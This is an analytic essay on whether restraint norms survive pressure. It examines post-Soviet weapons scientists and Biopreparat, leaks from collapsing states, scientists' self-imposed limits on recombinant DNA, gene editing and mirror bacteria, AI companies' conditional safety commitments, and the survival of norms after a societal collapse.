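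Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of Ball's lecture, reports that 12 percent of scientists who had received Western grants would consider a job in a country such as North Korea, compared with 25 percent of the rest. Russian grants made no difference. Ball concluded that Western assistance worked, which is plausible, but the grants were not assigned at random. Scientists who win foreign grants may have better prospects at home, or better chances of a job in Germany or the United States, and so less interest in North Korea. Scientists who said they would consider a job might well never take one, and the work need not have involved weapons.

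The same survey asked about duty and responsibility. Gerber and Ball (2008), in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that most scientists still held these norms, though many did not:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists have a duty to serve Russia's interests | 71% | 13% |
| Scientists are responsible for how others use their work | 65% | 20% |
| A scientist should never do work that could harm society in the wrong hands | 62% | 20% |
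| It is unrealistic to expect scientists to worry about this when money rules everything | about 50% | 37% |
| A scientist's first duty is to feed his family, not ethical concerns | 26% | about 50% |

Nobody had asked these questions in Soviet times, so the answers can't show how far the norms had declined. Younger scientists were less likely to hold them, which Gerber and Ball attribute to the end of Soviet training and propaganda. If they are right, a norm can outlast the institution that taught it, then fade as the people who learned it retire. But people may also become more conscientious with age, and a single survey isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

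The duty to serve Russia might stop a scientist from helping a country that could threaten Russia, but during the Cold War the same duty was a reason to build weapons. Only the second and third statements in the table resemble a norm of restraint, and about a third of the scientists did not endorse them.

The survey missed many of the scientists who mattered most, including those at the nuclear weapons laboratories, because the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. Ball and Gerber later surveyed 600 scientists at eleven closed biological institutes and got very similar results. They left those answers out of their analysis because they had to let the institutes' own employees ask the questions. Among the scientists at the open institutes, those who had worked on weapons were no more or less willing to go abroad than their colleagues.

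### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons programme broke the norm long before the state collapsed. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, a few months after the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. The British draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

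Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work, was the centre of the new effort. In *Biohazard*, Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, described a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make diseases resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents as weapons. At least seven factories were ready to begin making thousands of tonnes within a year if war with the United States seemed near. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes the Soviet programme as by far the largest of its kind.

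The Soviet government hid its biological weapons programme for years. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect, and they learned the programme's scale only after the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in October 1989. This fits the repeated-game model, in which slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Many of the scientists also believed that the United States was cheating. American intelligence had encouraged that belief by using a double agent to tell Moscow after 1969 that a secret American programme continued. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the false messages had not affected the decision to break the Biological Weapons Convention.

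American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow about the Soviet biological weapons programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, but left the same officers in charge. Western funding eventually opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to outsiders and helped convert them to civilian work. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so nobody outside Russia could say whether work on weapons continued there.

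The state therefore began the violation while it was strong, and the programme shrank as the state weakened. Collapse led to defections, shortages and a need for foreign help, which made the programme harder to hide and to continue. The laboratories that stayed closed belonged to the army, the part of the old state that survived best.

### Iraq, Libya, Syria and South Africa

Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its chemical and biological weapons in 1991, so few were left to steal when its government fell in 2003. American troops later found about 5,000 old chemical shells, rockets and bombs. In May 2004 insurgents set off a sarin shell as a roadside bomb, apparently without knowing it was a chemical weapon. Looters at the Tuwaitha nuclear site emptied barrels of uranium concentrate so they could store water in them.

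The more serious leak was of people with weapons expertise. In January 2015 the US military announced that an air strike had killed an Islamic State chemical weapons engineer who had worked at Saddam Hussein's main production site and joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005. The Islamic State made its mustard gas partly in university laboratories in Mosul. The gas was crude and killed few people, but the case shows that the danger described in the survey could happen. The engineer didn't have to emigrate, because the armed group he joined was in his own country.

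Libya had destroyed about half of its 25 tonnes of mustard agent when an uprising began in February 2011. Fighters and smugglers took huge numbers of conventional weapons, many of which reached wars elsewhere in Africa. Nobody is known to have taken the mustard agent. Most of it sat in heavy containers at a remote desert depot, while rifles are easy to carry and sell. The norm against chemical weapons may also have helped, because the new government reported a stock that Muammar Gaddafi had hidden, and it finished destroying the mustard agent with foreign help.

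Syria shipped out its declared chemical stockpile by June 2014, two months before the Islamic State captured a major government air base at Tabqa. The disarmament deal did not stop the government's chemical attacks, but it probably kept tonnes of sarin ingredients out of reach of any group that captured such bases. When the government itself fell in December 2024, Israel bombed suspected chemical sites within days. The new authorities, like Libya's, wanted foreign recognition and let inspectors in.

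South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs before its political system changed. President F. W. de Klerk had them taken apart in 1990 and 1991, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and told the public only in March 1993, a year before the election that ended white rule. He gave up the bombs because the Soviet threat had faded, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and he wanted to end the country's isolation. Many people suspect he also didn't want to leave them to a black government. The shutdown of the country's chemical and biological weapons programme was less orderly. Its former head made trips to Libya that alarmed the United States and Britain, and in 1995 Nelson Mandela's government rehired him, partly to keep an eye on him. When police arrested him on drug charges in 1997, they found trunks of programme documents that he should have destroyed.

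### What prevented disaster, and what could have leaked

Where the weapons themselves stayed out of the wrong hands, some organisation had usually kept control of them or destroyed them in time. The Soviet missile forces stayed intact, and South Africa and Syria removed their weapons while their governments still functioned. Norms seem to have influenced mainly the new governments, which wanted recognition and found that it depended partly on joining the treaties. This influence requires outsiders who still care about the norm and have something to offer. The scientists' own scruples are harder to credit because, although they probably reduced the number willing to sell, the survey suggests that thousands might have listened to an offer.

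A lack of buyers may have mattered as much. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist who was desperate for work. He offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in March 1992 and to the president of a Russian region the next year, but reportedly received no response. The potential buyers' caution or lack of interest, rather than his own scruples, prevented a sale.

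Several leaks came to light, often by luck. In 1992 an engineer at a laboratory near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, in amounts small enough to pass as normal losses. Police caught him only because he was travelling with neighbours who had stolen batteries. In 1995 a Russian banker, Ivan Kivelidi, died after someone put a nerve agent on his telephone, and a chemist from a state laboratory admitted selling the poison. Around 2001 smugglers sold 18 nuclear-capable cruise missiles from Ukraine, without warheads, to Iran and China, and Ukraine confirmed the sale only in 2005.

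Nobody knows what share of thefts the authorities detect. If it is one in four, every known case implies about three unknown ones. The absence of a nuclear explosion is some evidence against large thefts, since a simple bomb needs tens of kilograms of uranium, far more than the known thefts involved. It is weaker evidence against thefts of material that someone may have stolen and never managed to use.

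Knowledge is even harder to trace. About 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated, according to a Pentagon adviser cited in Issues in Science and Technology, and no one knew how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. Leitenberg thinks virtually no proliferation took place from the programme, though he qualifies this with "apparently". Scientists could also teach foreign students without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The Russian government closed the course in 1998 on security grounds. The National Academies warned that one or two scientists could do serious damage, as the physicist Klaus Fuchs did by giving American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

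At least one Soviet weapons scientist may have taken his expertise abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed. In November 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran develop a system for setting off high explosives that could be used in a nuclear bomb. A member state had told the agency that the expert had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Journalists identified him as a former Soviet scientist, and the man they named denied working on nuclear weapons for Iran. The expert was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, so the public learned of his work about nine years after it ended.

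## Do scientists and companies keep their limits when rivals do not?

Soviet weapons scientists had to decide on their own whether to sell their skills. Other scientists have tried to set limits in advance, by agreeing as a profession not to do certain experiments. More recently, AI companies have published limits on their own work. Usually no treaty requires these limits, and whoever breaks one first may win a patent or a market.

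### The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a method simple enough for many laboratories to use.

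In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group of scientists at MIT, and in July they published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to pause the most dangerous experiments. According to the encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference*, they also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting. Scientists paused the experiments, the NIH set up the committee, and the meeting took place.

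The pause covered two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The letter only urged caution about other animal DNA, so most molecular biologists could carry on as before, though many scientists still protested. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" can only mean that no one published or admitted a forbidden experiment. The Soviet Union sent scientists to the international meeting, and at about the same time it was setting up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons organization.

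The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if each experiment used precautions that matched its estimated risk. These included sealed cabinets and filtered air, or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits. The NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within three years, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than feared.

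Asilomar's organisers made agreement easier by leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. They also had a selfish reason to act, since many scientists expected politicians to write stricter rules if they didn't write their own.

Commercial competition began after the pause had ended, so it tested the guidelines rather than the pause. In 1977 and 1978 three groups raced to make human insulin in bacteria. Researchers at the University of California in San Francisco used a carrier molecule before the NIH had certified it. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one, but the breach became public and a Senate committee questioned them. A Harvard team needed the strictest kind of laboratory to work with the human gene, so its members flew to Porton Down, the British germ warfare centre, where their attempt failed. The new company Genentech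 won by building its gene from chemicals, which was much less restricted under the guidelines. The rules evidently shaped how these groups competed, even though a great deal of money was at stake. But Genentech's method was also scientifically sound, so obeying the rules didn't put the company at much of a disadvantage.

### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the resulting child can pass the change on. It became practical after 2012 with CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA. In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. They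 said laboratory research on embryos could continue.

Less than three years later, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a third edited child was born the next year. The medical case was weak because, although the fathers had HIV, clinics could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm.

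In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, He Jiankui was disputing how the norm applied, not the norm itself. His application for ethical approval, which Chinese investigators later called a forgery, cited a 2017 report by the American academies that had accepted the possibility of trials for serious diseases. Almost nobody agreed with his reading, and more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day.

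Several American scientists had known about his plans. Some told him that they disapproved, but none raised the alarm in public. The norm made them uncomfortable but was too weak to make them report a colleague. The public learned of the births only when he was ready to publicise them and journalists came across his trial registration.

He Jiankui's university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime from March 2021.

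The violation did not spread, as Panke and Petersohn's 2012 account would predict for one punished this heavily. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos, but Russia's health ministry called this premature and he did not go ahead. Baylis and colleagues surveyed national policies in 2020 and found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and that none explicitly permitted them. In 2023 a third international summit again called the practice unacceptable for the time being.

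It is hard to say how much of this restraint came from the norm or the prison sentence, because few people had much to gain from editing embryos. Couples who carry a genetic disease can nearly always have a healthy child by screening embryos and implanting an unaffected one, and editing can damage an embryo's DNA in ways that are hard to detect.

Some investors began to back embryo editing in 2025. Several start-ups, including Manhattan Genomics, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, said they wanted to make it safe enough to use. Preventive had raised about $30 million, some of it from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase. In the United States, a clause in the annual federal spending law, first passed in 2015, has prevented the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application for a trial. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November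 2025 that Preventive had looked into working in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. South Africa had issued research guidelines in 2024 that set conditions for heritable editing, although its health law appears to forbid it.

Preventive promised not to attempt a pregnancy until research had shown that editing was safe. That addresses the 2015 condition on safety but not the one requiring broad societal consensus. If companies and regulators come to treat safety as the only question, the norm will have lost half its content without anyone openly rejecting it, much as Chafetz and Pozen describe. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy researchers and companies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat existing patients and would suffer if another scandal turned the public against gene therapy, so they have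 a commercial interest in policing the norm.

None of the three companies had announced a pregnancy by the end of 2025. The real test will come if one of them decides its method is ready and finds a government willing to allow it.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. The molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice it. Most of the viruses and other predators that limit ordinary bacteria would be unable to attack it. If it could live on nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through the environment and cause fatal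 infections in people, animals and plants.

The group included scientists who had wanted to build such a cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her work towards one. She and her co-authors asked funders not to support any attempt. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

Nobody has announced plans to defy the warning, but this is very weak evidence that the norm is strong. The 38 scientists thought that a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and would need large investments. A complete mirror cell also has little obvious commercial use. Governments at The Hague in 1899 found it similarly easy to renounce gas shells, which no army yet had.

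Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the 38 scientists wanted research on them to continue. Ting Zhu's laboratory in Hangzhou reported in 2022 that it had built a mirror version of an enzyme that copies DNA into RNA. A mirror ribosome, the machine that makes proteins, would be useful for producing drugs but would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Researchers disagree about whether to stop before building one. A limit placed just before the final step to a mirror cell would require them to give up less research today, but it would leave much less time to catch someone who meant to cross it.

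### Conditional promises at AI companies

AI developers stand to gain far more than any of these biologists, and several have made their own safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

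These clauses resemble governments' reservations to the Geneva Protocol, except that retaliation with gas was supposed to deter violations by hurting the violator. A company that lowers its safeguards because a rival has low ones does not harm the rival and adds to the risk for everybody else.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have the best-known promise to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it not to train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points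 out that the old policy had presented some of those measures as unilateral commitments.

Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time*, "We felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop", as quoted by Firstpost. A week before the change, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told an interviewer that the company was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

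Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* presented the change as a dropped pledge. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, answered in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the old one. Earlier versions had warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought the company was making a commitment it could not back out of. If he is right, the original promise was weaker than it looked, and the first serious competitive pressure revealed that weakness rather than breaking a firm rule.

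Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay development in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
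| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic says that it would still strongly consider pausing in a close race against careless rivals, but it does not promise to do so. Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the least caution in this same situation.

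METR, a research group that assesses AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

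Anthropic's November declaration is some evidence that the company had not revised the definition of this threshold in April and again in July to suit itself, because it could have waited for a model that clearly qualified. But the declaration also had milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier, when the old policy would have required the company to stop training if it lacked the safeguards required at a threshold.

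### A pause without a pledge

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had already disagreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. But in early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

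On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

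Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their day, so that safety and security could keep pace with development (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each such model before using it for research on making AI more capable.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have a model of how fast AI could come to automate AI research, and they used it to estimate what these steps would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results:

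| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a future law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

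A 42-day delay therefore gains only two or three days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. This is probably mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the AI models they already have, so the next training run starts later but uses better methods. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the gain.

Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 14-day waits would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so this is not independent confirmation. All these figures depend on assumptions that nobody can yet check about how much faster research goes when AI does it.

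If the estimate for the pretraining delay is roughly right, Anthropic gave up much less of its research lead than Amodei's description suggests, although releasing the product later could still lose it customers. Slowing progress was only part of his purpose. Six weeks of security work might also prevent a theft of the weights, a benefit the forecast doesn't measure.

Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that the pause was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving staff and computers to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't know what the company's schedule would have been without a pause.

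Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in February, but paused anyway in November. Its conduct became a little more cautious even though its obligation had become weaker, which illustrates why compliance and robustness need separate measures. Amodei hopes to formalise the new steps over time, but on 2 December Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current.

Competitive pressure may also have eased. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of the post, suggested that Chinese developers had begun to fall behind because American companies had made it harder to copy their models. If so, a realist could say that Anthropic slowed down when it became safer to do so.

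### Should one company stop alone?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. He also thinks a leading company can improve others by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" is a small norm cascade driven by companies' wish to attract staff. It probably works less well for a long pause, which is very expensive, than for practices that cost companies little.

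Dearnaley put the argument against stopping alone into numbers. Suppose a company thinks that things have an 80 percent chance of going well if it leads the race, but only 60 percent if someone else does. Stopping then lowers the chance from 80 to 60 percent unless it changes what rivals do. Suppose also that a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95 percent, and that stopping has a probability *q* of bringing one about. Stopping is the better choice if

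0.95*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) > 0.8

which requires *q* to be above about 57 percent. Few people would put it that high. But the result depends on the company's belief that it is much safer than its rivals, and every company in a race can believe that about itself. If the chance is 70 percent whoever leads, even a small possibility of a general slowdown makes stopping worthwhile.

Lifland and his colleagues dispute the other numbers. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no company or country can solve the problem by using its lead to work carefully. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, they would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. Their plan requires China to respond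 to the pause, and there is little evidence so far that it would.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). His objection is strong if the danger is close. Amodei would presumably reply that other developers are heading towards the same danger and that some of them would handle it worse.

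### Why the outcomes differ

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Edited children | Mirror bacteria | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could break the limit | Some university laboratories | Many fertility clinics with a skilled editor | Nobody yet | A few companies, with Chinese rivals close behind |
| What they would gain | A few months' lead in publishing | Fame, and perhaps later a market | Very little | Enormous profits and possibly military advantage |
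| How others would find out | Mostly from publications | From a birth, if the parents or scientists talk | From publications and orders for unusual materials | Releases are public, but training and internal use are not |
| Who could punish | Research funders | Courts and medical regulators | Research funders | Governments, if they choose to |
| What happened | Held for seven months, then gave way to rules | One known violator, severely punished | Not yet tested | Companies made their promises conditional |

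How much people stood to gain by abandoning their limits best fits the outcomes. Scientists kept their limits when they had little to lose by waiting, and companies weakened theirs when they might lose the market by waiting. Having few competitors helped less than one might expect, since advanced AI has few serious competitors and the weakest commitments. But four cases can't separate these influences, because the case where people had the most to gain also has the most secrecy and the least reliable punishment.

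The insulin race suggests that the prospect of profit alone doesn't make competitors abandon a limit. The competitors wanted a valuable product but mostly obeyed the guidelines, partly because the university groups depended on NIH grants and the guidelines left everyone a way to continue their work. No funder has similar leverage over AI companies, and their investors mostly reward speed. Governments could fill that role. In June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about twenty days, according to Parekh, so it can evidently restrain a developer when it wants to.

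Many people inside the companies want this kind of help. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down. OpenAI agreed that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that the companies resemble Granovetter's reluctant crowd, in which many would hold back if they were confident that enough others would.

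That confidence is hard to get. Anthropic admits in its policy that it often won't know whether its conditional promises apply, because it will lack the information. It has begun to give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, and Amodei wants a law that would require every leading developer to do the same. Until its rivals accept such evaluators, Anthropic can't verify their restraint, even though it can prove its own.

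## Would restraint survive the collapse of a whole society?

AI companies answer to investors, customers and governments, and the new states that inherited Soviet weapons wanted loans and recognition from countries that had not collapsed. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic destroyed most governments at once, hardly anyone would be left to reward restraint or punish violations, but many of the weapons and much of the knowledge of how to make them would remain. No society with modern weapons has collapsed that completely. The survivors and their descendants might keep the norm against the weapons that ruined them, lose it, or hold it more strongly than before.

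### What writers on the long-term future argue

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered a larger version of this question in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). Some people who care about the very distant future had argued that only extinction mattered much, because humanity would recover from anything less with its prospects almost unchanged. Beckstead also thought full recovery significantly more likely than not, but saw no grounds for being confident of it. A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people could degrade the culture and institutions behind scientific and social progress. Culture might become less tolerant, or authoritarian governments might gain power over open ones.

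His most relevant worry for weapons is a return to war between states. If a catastrophe reversed the trend towards peace while technology kept advancing, a secret programme like the Soviet biological one could do far more damage.

This argument rests mainly on ignorance. Historians don't agree on why the last few centuries brought so much progress, and the world wars and the 1918 flu each killed no more than about 5 percent of the world's population. Beckstead compares humanity's position to that of someone who knows little about trees and can't tell whether a sapling will still grow tall after losing 40 percent of its branches. The Black Death of the 1340s killed between 17 and 45 percent of the world's people, by the estimates he cites, but many institutions survived. The English government could still cap wages by law in 1349, and England and France resumed their war a few years later.

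Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), also thinks survivors would probably rebuild, since civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world. He treats war between great powers as a "risk factor" because it could make later disasters more likely by driving states to develop worse weapons and destroying their trust in one another.

William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that moral progress depends heavily on chance. Most large societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history, and he thinks a world with modern technology could have kept it if the abolitionists had failed. If norms about weapons depend on chance in the same way, people who relearned physics would build the bomb again but wouldn't necessarily come to think its use wrong. But many cultures independently developed rules about sparing people who don't fight, and Tannenwald derives the nuclear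 taboo from these rules, so a similar norm might well appear again.

Other writers have focused on survival. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, leaves aside the chance of permanent stagnation or an unrecoverable dystopia. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that very little research on such catastrophes looks beyond the probability of "recovery", and that few writers define the word. The essay proposes calling a society recovered once it has regained every technology short of those that could make it collapse again. By that definition, recovery would return people to the point where they need restraint.

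These writers rely on argument, illustrated with some history. None of them had a case in which a norm against a weapon was tested by the collapse of a whole society.

### Would survivors remember?

The best reason to expect a stronger norm is that survivors would know what the weapons do. In Japan, for example, survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades, and in 1967 the prime minister declared that the country would not possess them, make them or allow them in.

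After the bombings, American occupation authorities censored reports about the effects of the bombs. Japanese revulsion became a mass movement only in 1954, when fallout from an American test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Campaigners then collected more than 30 million signatures. They relied on newspapers, doctors, schools and local associations, which existed because Japan still had a functioning society after losing two cities and the war.

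Some people also drew the opposite lesson from Hiroshima. Stalin sped up the Soviet bomb project within weeks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Japan itself has relied on American nuclear protection. Survivors of a larger disaster might likewise decide that nobody should have such weapons, or that they should never be without them again.

The lesson might also be narrow. Beckstead doubts that a catastrophe would be much of a "warning shot" about other dangers. People often cite the 1918 flu when they argue for preparing against pandemics, but it did little to warn anyone about nuclear weapons. One reader, Soeren Mindermann, replied that a disaster caused by poor coordination might teach people to coordinate in general. Beckstead answered that terrible wars had probably done little to help countries cooperate on climate change. If he is right, the survivors of a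 nuclear war might loathe nuclear weapons and still be willing to use a pathogen. The survivors of an engineered pandemic might never learn that it was engineered.

A 2019 study by the Czech researcher Václav Fanta and colleagues gives some evidence of how long such memories last. It covered 1,293 settlements founded in the Vltava river basin over nine centuries, a period with seven extreme floods. For about a generation after each flood, people built new settlements in safer places, but the next generation built closer to the river again. The researchers concluded that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses. Medieval villagers had no films or photographs to remind them, but the finding is still discouraging, because a useful weapon gives people a reason to forget, as the benefits of living near water did. Fewer than 100,000 registered survivors of the atomic bombings were still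 alive in 2025, and their average age was about 86.

### When nobody is left to punish

Two of Tannenwald's three sources of restraint depend on other people's disapproval, at home or abroad. If a submarine commander's country no longer existed, only orders and personal conviction could restrain the commander. Each British prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Restraint could therefore depend on the private beliefs of someone already dead. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said that he would have retaliated if he had thought it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. Denis Healey, who would have made the decision in the 1960s if Harold Wilson had died, said that he would not have retaliated.

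In the following years, groups of survivors might compete for food, fuel and land. As in the repeated-game model, a group that doubts it will last the winter has little reason to fear later retaliation. Without satellites or inspectors, nobody could easily check what a rival had kept. Violations cascade only when people hear about them, so broken communication might stop a breach in one region from spreading to others, although rumours could do the same harm as real breaches.

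How long the weapons would stay usable also matters. Most modern nuclear warheads contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that decays by half about every 12 years, so only about a quarter would remain after 25 years without maintenance. Many also have electronic locks. Most inherited warheads would probably stop working as designed within a few decades, but their uranium and plutonium would last for many thousands of years, and written knowledge of how to use these materials might last as long.

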